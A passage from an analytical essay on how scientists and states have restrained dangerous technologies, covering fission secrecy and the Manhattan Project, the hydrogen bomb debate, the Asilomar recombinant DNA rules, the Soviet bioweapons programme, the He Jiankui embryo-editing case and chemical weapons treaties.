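After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications and had not yet made their names. The committee did almost nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

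Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own on how to build a nuclear reactor. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement by Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson. They had found that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the result secret.

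In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that the common form of uranium would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implied that officials were responsible for the secrecy, and persuaded Turner to delay publication.

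A few weeks later two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not connected it with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had obtained a seat on a committee of the National Research Council and had begun writing to journal editors, asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His reviewers would pass harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a few colleagues. He expected to publish the sensitive papers later, with their original dates and a note praising the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed. Within weeks the physicists had imposed full censorship on American fission research, with no government participation. When Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that winter,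 it submitted its results to the *Physical Review*, which did not publish them until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

Unlike Szilard in 1939, Breit could write on behalf of an official scientific body and had editors who could enforce his rule by refusing to print a paper. But the war probably mattered more. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis".

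By this time secrecy also served the interests of the physicists' own countries. The physicists were hiding results from Germany while their research continued, and Szilard had helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. Breit's committee is good evidence that a profession can control information when its members agree and its journals cooperate, but much weaker evidence that a profession can make its own government forgo a weapon.

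### What the silence achieved, and what it gave away

The clearest benefit came from withholding Fermi's carbon measurement. German scientists ran their own experiments later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

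However, Fermi's figure would have removed only one of the German project's obstacles. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a divided research community whose leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, was unclear about how much uranium a bomb would need. In 1942 the armaments minister asked Heisenberg what resources he wanted, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that the minister concluded the physicists weren't serious.

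Information also leaked. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published a method for calculating how much uranium an explosion would need, though he wondered whether he should. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used it to estimate that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), Soviet researchers learned from a *New York Times* article in 1940 how far foreign nuclear work had advanced.

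Breit's reviewers kept individual results from foreign readers, but the gap in publications was so complete that it alerted Soviet physicists to the American project. In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and American scientists published no response. JF Ptak Science Books quotes a colleague of his group who later recalled this lack of response as one of the things that convinced the Soviets that America was working on a bomb. After the German invasion halted Soviet nuclear research, Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He rightly concluded that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart the research.

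Flerov's letter probably made little difference. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books leaves open whether the letter alone would have had any effect, and the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, credit Flerov's superior Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues with noticing the missing papers, and say that the gap confirmed suspicions they already had. By the time Flerov wrote, Soviet spies had supplied much better evidence, including news of German work and the report of a British government committee that thought a bomb feasible. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

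### Refusal and dissent inside the Manhattan Project

In 1942 the US Army took charge of the bomb programme, soon known as the Manhattan Project. It vetted the scientists and limited what each could learn about the others' work. This made it hard for a professional norm to form, because the scientists couldn't freely discuss what they were building or why.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 because he believed the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in 1944 it became clear that Germany had no bomb, and Rotblat left before Christmas. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany was known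 to have no bomb.

Rotblat's departure had little chance of starting a movement, because his colleagues didn't know it was an act of conscience. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier that portrayed him as a spy, and the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009).

Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, but almost nobody left the project. Rotblat reported several reasons his colleagues gave. Many wanted to know whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Habit and haste mattered too, and CERN Courier mentions a participant who forgot to think about why he had joined.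 Colleagues did not penalize these people for staying, but leaving could bring suspicion and professional loss. Each could also reason that the project would finish the bomb without him.

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were less busy because they had largely solved their main problems, and they had time to argue about the bomb's use. One of them was James Franck. As a German officer in the First World War, he had served in the unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield. His friend Bohr had harshly criticised him for it, and Franck came to regret it deeply, according to *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, an essay in The Atlantic by the political scientist John Mark Hansen.

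On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, a committee of seven Chicago scientists, chaired by Franck and including Szilard and Seaborg, finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The report warned that America could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the underlying physics. Franck's committee expected an arms race unless countries agreed on effective international control. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, to preserve the trust that such an agreement would need.

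Franck took the report to Washington, but on 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision. Its scientific advisers, including Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told it they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. So the profession was divided, and its most influential members sided with the government.

Szilard tried once more with a petition dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed it, asking Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and the Army held it until 1 August. It apparently never reached Truman, who was at the Potsdam conference. The bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

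The signatories didn't threaten to stop work, and by then a strike would have achieved little because the government already had the bombs and the people who knew how to use them. A mass refusal in 1942 or 1943 could have caused a serious delay, but most of the scientists then feared that Hitler would build a bomb first.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, much earlier than American officials had expected. Edward Teller and other physicists urged the government to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, or "superbomb", which would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen and could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that now ran the nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member.

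The scientists were in a much better position than Szilard had been in 1945, because the government had asked for their advice before anyone had built the weapon. In their report of 30 October, all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. They gave technical reasons, such as the lack of a proven design and the reactor capacity it would take from ordinary atomic weapons. But they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years, so their case did not depend on the bomb being impossible.

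Their main objection was moral. Six members thought the superbomb might become "a weapon of genocide" because its explosive power had no limit, and they wanted the United States never to build it. They hoped that American restraint would set an example. They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi went further and called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted America to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one.

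On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* says its supporters won by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. The committee could only advise, and Truman could find other eminent physicists who disagreed with it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, at first declined to help but joined after the Korean War began that summer. Fermi, who had called the weapon evil, also did calculations for it.

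Evidence from Soviet archives partly supports each side of that debate. Kurchatov began work on a hydrogen bomb as soon as the first Soviet atomic bomb exploded, according to The New York Review of Books, so American restraint would have come too late to prevent the programme from starting. Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas made the first Soviet hydrogen bomb possible, later wrote that he and his colleagues had considered their work essential to a balance of power. But Holloway finds that Truman's decision and the later American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. If Truman had taken the committee's advice, the hydrogen bomb might have come later, though probably not many years later.

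In 1954 the government held a security hearing on Oppenheimer, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and revoked his security clearance. Teller testified against him, and many physicists shunned Teller as a result. This social sanction hurt Teller badly because he lost friends, but he kept his political support and later directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore. Oppenheimer kept his colleagues' respect but never advised the government on nuclear weapons again.

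### Civilian control and the plan for international ownership

The scientists did better when they asked politicians to change the law. In the autumn of 1945 veterans of the project formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied against military control of atomic energy, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave control to a civilian commission.

The scientists lost the argument about openness. The federation's founders maintained that there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports, but the Act made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced them. Aidinoff and Kaiser trace this legal system to military procedures, some from the First World War, so Congress didn't need the example physicists had set in Szilard's campaign of 1939 and 1940. The FBI and a congressional committee soon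 targeted the federation and its members with leaks and accusations of Communist sympathies. Secrecy rules helped to silence critics, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence against their clients.

The scientists' most ambitious proposal was for international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson. The same mines and plants can serve power stations and bombs, and the advisers doubted that inspectors could catch cheating in plants that governments owned. They therefore wanted an international authority to own or manage all the dangerous facilities, from uranium mines to the plants that produced bomb material, and to license safer activities to individual countries. Any government that ran its own uranium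 mine would then be openly breaking the rules, and the others would have time to respond.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept much of the original proposal but added punishments for violators, which no great power could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, and news of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project had further reduced trust.

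Baruch's ban on vetoes was unacceptable to Moscow, but dropping it probably wouldn't have saved the plan. According to the New York Review of Books, Stalin would have rejected the plan anyway, because he strongly suspected a scheme to make the American monopoly permanent. He had also begun his own crash programme ten months earlier. The scientists had designed a way to detect cheating, but Stalin wanted a bomb more than an assurance that nobody else would have one.

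### The scientists and later arms control

Hansen takes a much more favourable view in The Atlantic. He credits the Chicago scientists and their allies with civilian control, and with successful campaigns for test bans, non-proliferation agreements and arms control. He even says that the system they fostered has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945. This claim is hard to test, because fear of retaliation and a wider norm against nuclear use could also explain why no one has used them.

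His case on arms control is more persuasive. Franck's committee had identified the central problem before the first test, and the Acheson-Lilienthal advisers had worked out why governments would need more than promises. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect nuclear plants rather than own them, but it addressed the same overlap between civilian and military uses. That year Rotblat helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and the organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts against nuclear weapons.

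The scientists had the most influence when governments had their own reasons to listen. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests above ground and under water in 1963, after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. All three already had hydrogen bombs, and the treaty let them continue testing underground.

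## Genetic engineering: scientists' rules, a secret weapons programme and gene-edited babies

Szilard asked physicists to hide certain results, but not to stop their experiments. In 1974 a group of American biologists went further and asked colleagues everywhere to put off some experiments. People still cite this as the best example of scientists governing themselves. But in the same decade the Soviet Union began using the new biology to make weapons, and in 2018 a Chinese researcher produced gene-edited babies after leading scientists had called doing so irresponsible.

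### The experiments biologists put off

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They called the product recombinant DNA and usually copied it by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that multiplies quickly. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease.

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that one of Berg's students described the plan at a workshop in New York, and that a microbiologist there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, alarmed that he might put the virus's genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg asked other scientists what they thought and then postponed the experiment,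 although no rule required him to.

After more biologists raised the issue in 1973, the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee chaired by Berg. The next July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other, which might spread cancer, would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses. The committee also wanted an international meeting, and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. It admitted that it had little evidence of any danger and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

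The people who signed had a lot to give up. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method and could have used it before anyone else.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but the whole field observed the moratorium. Compliance was easier because the pause was meant to be short, the field was small, and nobody had a product to sell. A scientist who broke the moratorium would also have had to publish the results to get credit for them, which would have exposed the breach.

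### What the scientists decided at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. (AI researchers met there in 2017 to agree on principles for their own field.) *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead, as long as the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment.

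They described four levels of containment:

- For minimal risk, researchers would wear lab coats, disinfect spills and not eat or smoke in the laboratory.
- For low risk, they would also stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, keep visitors out and use safety cabinets for work that produced a fine spray.
- For moderate risk, they would wear gloves when handling infectious material and keep the air pressure low, so that air flowed into the laboratory rather than out.
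- For high risk, they would work behind airlocks, shower on leaving and treat the laboratory's air and waste.

The scientists trusted biological barriers more. They planned to breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, which they thought would make the research safer by many orders of magnitude. The two higher levels required such organisms. Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature would usually need only minimal precautions, but copying random pieces of monkey DNA would need weakened bacteria and a moderate-risk laboratory.

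They still wanted scientists to defer three kinds of experiment: copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The agreement required fairly little of most scientists. A biologist could usually still run a risky experiment by finding a better laboratory or waiting for a safer strain, so cheating only saved some time. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that Asilomar made the research easier to pursue, and that biologists would not have accepted much stricter limits. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that a profession can give up something valuable permanently. The statement also dealt only with accidents and did not address people who might make a dangerous germ on purpose.

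### From a promise to a condition of funding

The voluntary agreement began to weaken within about a year. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, had to turn the Asilomar principles into official guidelines. Environmental law seemed to require a long study of the guidelines' effects first, and NIH risked a lawsuit if it published them without one. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson says he went ahead anyway, partly because the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He was defending his own decision, but he was also able to see closely how researchers were behaving.

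The guidelines took effect on 23 June 1976 and applied to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, according to NIH (1976). They were not law, but NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its money. Biologists were also already used to taking guidance from its committees. Other federal agencies soon imposed the same conditions on the researchers they funded. Enforcement now relied on funding rather than social pressure, although scientists still wrote most of the rules.

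An incident at the University of California, San Francisco, showed how well this worked. In early 1977 a team there used bacteria to copy the rat gene for insulin. Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that on 1 March the researchers learned they had accidentally broken the guidelines. They had used a piece of DNA to carry the gene that NIH's advisers had approved but its director had not yet certified. The head of the laboratory consulted a senior NIH official, and on 19 March one of the researchers destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was technically inferior and less safe. In May the laboratory announced its success at a press conference without mentioning the breach.

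The rule was strong enough to make an ambitious team destroy a valuable result. But the breach stayed private, and obeying the rule made the experiment slightly more dangerous.

In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, committed a more serious breach. He put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy who had an inherited blood disease, without his university's approval. He resigned as head of his division and lost some of his federal grants. NIH could penalise him for work done abroad because he still depended on its money at home.

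The guidelines didn't bind private companies. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that most of industry had decided to follow them voluntarily. Companies had their own reasons to comply. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills on the research in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties, and an accident at a company that had ignored the guidelines would have made a harsh law more likely. Companies would also need government approval to sell any drug they made.

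None of those bills passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and Senator Edward Kennedy's proposal for a national commission died in the House of Representatives partly because two committee chairmen disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Congress also took no action on a 1980 bill that would only have made companies report their work to the government. A working set of professional rules may have helped prevent a law, but lawmakers also lost interest because the research was beginning to look safer.

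By 1978 NIH had accepted that its rules were stricter than necessary. In April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and Allen Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, with no penalties. That July NIH exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. But in February 1982 its advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Some of the founders had turned against the effort much earlier. Distillations reports that Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The research had probably lost two or three years at most.

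### Cambridge and the missing public

Everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist, apart from a few lawyers and other guests. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the organisers wanted public opinion to inform the standards but not dictate them. This annoyed people who lived near the laboratories, because an escaped germ could infect them too.

On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. He warned that something might crawl out of a laboratory "such as a Frankenstein", according to Time's *Doomsday*. At the city council's request, the two universities suspended their moderate-risk experiments while a board of local citizens studied the subject. If the board couldn't agree on acceptable rules, the council might ban the work completely.

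The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that the additions included a city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. In February 1977 the council made nearly all the recommendations law, and even Vellucci voted in favour. The ordinance applied regardless of who funded the research, unlike the NIH guidelines.

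Aidinoff and Kaiser think this process built public trust and helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. It may have helped, but companies also had an obvious reason to settle next to Harvard and MIT. The uncertainty also drove some researchers away. Thomas Maniatis, a Harvard biologist, moved his work to a more secure laboratory in New York State, and others went abroad.

Excluding other people from the meeting had made the scientists look self-interested, and it had also led them to adopt rules that were too strict. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists should have consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. When NIH revised its guidelines in 1978, the government added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists.

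### The Soviet weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, and the Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians. But Soviet leaders had already approved a large secret expansion of their biological weapons programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation created in the early 1970s that appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus.

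Soviet leaders had several motives for their secret weapons programme. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials didn't believe him. They also feared falling behind in a science with obvious military uses, because Soviet genetics was weak after Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that molecular biology could produce better weapons. The money would also help his field catch up. So a leading scientist had encouraged the state to break the norm, much as Teller had pressed for the hydrogen bomb.

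The programme's scientists wanted germs that would withstand medical treatment, and they produced strains of dangerous bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. Berg's committee had listed such experiments first among those to defer.

Biopreparat could offer young scientists better pay, housing and equipment than most Soviet laboratories. Many learned the real purpose of the work only after they had joined. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* that a KGB officer admitted to him that a treaty banned biological weapons, but said the Americans were cheating. Scientists who believed this could think of their work as defence. Biopreparat's scientists could not publish their most important results, but the state rewarded them with secret degrees, prizes and promotion, so foreign journals and universities had very little they could take away from them.

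Foreign colleagues also had no good way to find out about the secret weapons work. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, and Soviet institutes published ordinary research while doing the secret work. Historians who say that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium can vouch only for laboratories that outsiders could see.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found that explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant.

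The convention had no inspectors who might have discovered the Soviet programme sooner. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered forbidding researchers to use recombinant DNA for biological weapons. It decided not to, Johnson reports, because the convention already covered such work and the Soviet Union had joined it. The decision suggests how much biologists trusted the convention, though a ban in the American guidelines would not have stopped Biopreparat.

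Defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while visiting Paris in 1989. The British and American governments challenged Mikhail Gorbachev in private and secured visits to some of the sites in 1991. In 1992, Alibek moved to the United States and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had existed.

The norm did have some effect on Soviet leaders, because they chose to lie about the weapons rather than defend them. But they sacrificed much less by hiding the programme than they would have by ending it. Pasechnik had more influence than any professional body because he took his evidence to governments that could put pressure on Moscow.

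### The norm against editing embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo so that later generations can inherit the change. Biologists had long discouraged it. From the mid-1980s, NIH's advisory committee would "not at present entertain" proposals to alter human DNA in this way, and Germany made it a crime. The question was mostly hypothetical at the time because nobody could do it reliably.

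This changed after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In early 2015 a group that included Berg, Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, urged scientists not to try to create edited babies. That December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society about the proposed use.

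The organisers gave a clear warning but no way to enforce it. They did not say who would decide whether society agreed, or what would happen to a scientist who went ahead. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies added that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight, which an impatient researcher could take as encouragement.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent infection at conception by washing the sperm, so the children had little to gain from the editing. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and their effects on the girls' health were unknown.

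Although He hid the project from the public, several American scientists knew or strongly suspected what he was planning, including researchers at Stanford, where he had once worked. Some told him not to do it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected and asked not to be told any more, but he remained an adviser until the news broke. Stanford later cleared its researchers of misconduct.

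The field had no office where these people could report such a plan. They may also have felt bound to keep a colleague's confidence, or assumed that somebody in China was supervising him. In the compliance condition described earlier, *p* depends on witnesses speaking up, and most of He's witnesses did not.

He cared a great deal about professional rewards. An ethics application for the project compared its importance to that of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had won a Nobel Prize. He presented his results at an international summit in Hong Kong, apparently expecting at least some admiration. A professional norm should therefore have been able to deter him, but he had badly misjudged how his colleagues would react. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so, and Baltimore called it "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". His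 university dismissed him.

Emery-Xu and colleagues count gene-edited babies among the misuses that Asilomar failed to prevent. That criticism is a little harsh on the scientists of 1975, who were writing rules for laboratory accidents. It is fairer to apply it to the 2015 summit, whose organisers had the gene editing of babies in mind.

### The court and the new laws

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the three men had forged ethics documents and pursued fame and profit. It also revealed that a third edited baby had been born. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the procedure since 2003 but set no clear criminal penalty, so the court convicted them of practising medicine without a licence.

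China closed the gap in March 2021, when its criminal law began to provide for up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited embryo in serious cases. Chinese agencies had supported He's earlier work on DNA sequencing, so the government was not hostile to ambitious genetics. But these babies only embarrassed it, and it could punish He without giving up any military or economic advantage.

Scientists also tried to repair their own norm. In 2019, 18 of them from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable editing while governments worked out a common framework. In 2021, experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended creating a way for people to report unsafe or illegal research, which He's confidants had lacked. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, tested the norm in 2019 when he said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Because he announced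 the plan in advance, scientists abroad could object. Russia's health ministry called the plan premature, and Rebrikov isn't known to have started a pregnancy.

### Companies that plan to edit embryos

In 2025 investors began to back American companies that hoped to make embryo editing a medical treatment. In October, Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced it had raised nearly $30 million. Its investors included Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, also wanted to correct mutations that cause disease. Both said they would do extensive research on safety first, and neither had announced a pregnancy by the end of the year.

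Three cell and gene therapy organisations had called that May for a ten-year international moratorium. One of them represents companies whose treatments do not alter what patients' children inherit. Those companies have reason to worry that a scandal over edited babies would turn the public against their treatments.

The new companies are easier to watch than He or Biopreparat, because a business that wants investors and customers has to advertise itself. But their rewards depend much less on their profession than those of the biologists in 1974, who needed their peers to accept their papers and NIH to fund their research. A company needs some scientists and doctors to work for it, but not the approval of the whole field, and a successful treatment could make its owners rich. Unlike Biopreparat, it doesn't have a government paying for its work and hiding it.

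Since December 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But federal agencies cannot use research money to control work they refuse to fund. According to Cook-Deegan, in the 1980s the government could not control or even monitor private clinics because it had refused to fund IVF research. A company could also move the work to another country. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had been looking for places that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates.

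## Norms among states: chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and landmines

No court or police force stands above governments to make them obey rules on weapons. Yet most governments have gone decades without using poison gas, nuclear bombs or landmines, even in wars they were losing. Campaigners against these weapons hoped to attach a *stigma* to them, which is a strong norm under which an act discredits those who commit it, whatever reason they give.

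When a weapon is stigmatized, a government's allies may refuse to join an operation that involves it, and its own officials may find it repugnant. Armies may also stop training with it, so a leader who suddenly wants it has no troops ready to use it. A treaty can add inspectors, deadlines and a formal way to accuse a member of cheating, but the other members still have to decide whether to punish anyone.

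### Bans on poison gas, 1899 to 1993

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, most of the great powers promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise was easy to make because no army had such shells. In April 1915, German troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. Germany's defenders argued that this didn't break the promise, since a cylinder isn't a projectile. Britain and France soon used gas as well. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 people and injured roughly a million more.

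The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. But countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in effect they promised only not to use them first. Italy had ratified the Protocol when it sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937.

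The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997, goes much further. It forbids members from developing, making or owning chemical weapons as well as using them. Each member must declare its weapons and weapons factories and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of weapons have peaceful uses. The OPCW's budget for 2027 provides for 241 of these visits, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

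The Convention now has 193 members. They declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

The negotiators could start from the 1925 norm, which hardly anyone disputed, but the treaty also depended on favourable politics. The Cold War was ending, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up the right to retaliate with gas and dropped a plan to keep 2% of the American stockpile until every country with chemical weapons had joined the treaty. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because it had nuclear weapons and the world's best conventional forces.

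### Stigma or fear of retaliation

Richard Price, a political scientist, argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that stigma explains much of the restraint between 1918 and the Convention. He thinks the promise of 1899 mattered even though Germany broke it, because it had set gas apart from other weapons before any general depended on it. After the First World War, the American chemical industry wanted protection from German imports, so it exaggerated what gas could do in the next war. Price thinks this backfired by making the public more afraid of gas. People came to condemn gas in itself, whereas they judged most other weapons by how they were used.

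The main rival explanation is that armies avoided gas because the enemy could retaliate and because gas worked badly. Wind can blow it back, soldiers in masks can fight on, and an attacking army has to cross the ground it has poisoned. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether gassing Germany would benefit Britain, and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it on practical grounds. This explanation also fits the cases where governments did use gas, because the Ethiopians and most Chinese soldiers had neither masks nor gas of their own.

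Fear of retaliation doesn't adequately explain why the United States didn't use gas against Japan in 1945. Japan could barely retaliate by then, and gas would have been effective against soldiers in the caves of Iwo Jima. American planners proposed using it there, but the United States didn't, even though it was willing to burn Japanese cities. The low military value of gas is also partly a result of the norm against it. Officers who disliked gas spent little time training with it, which left their armies badly prepared to use it.

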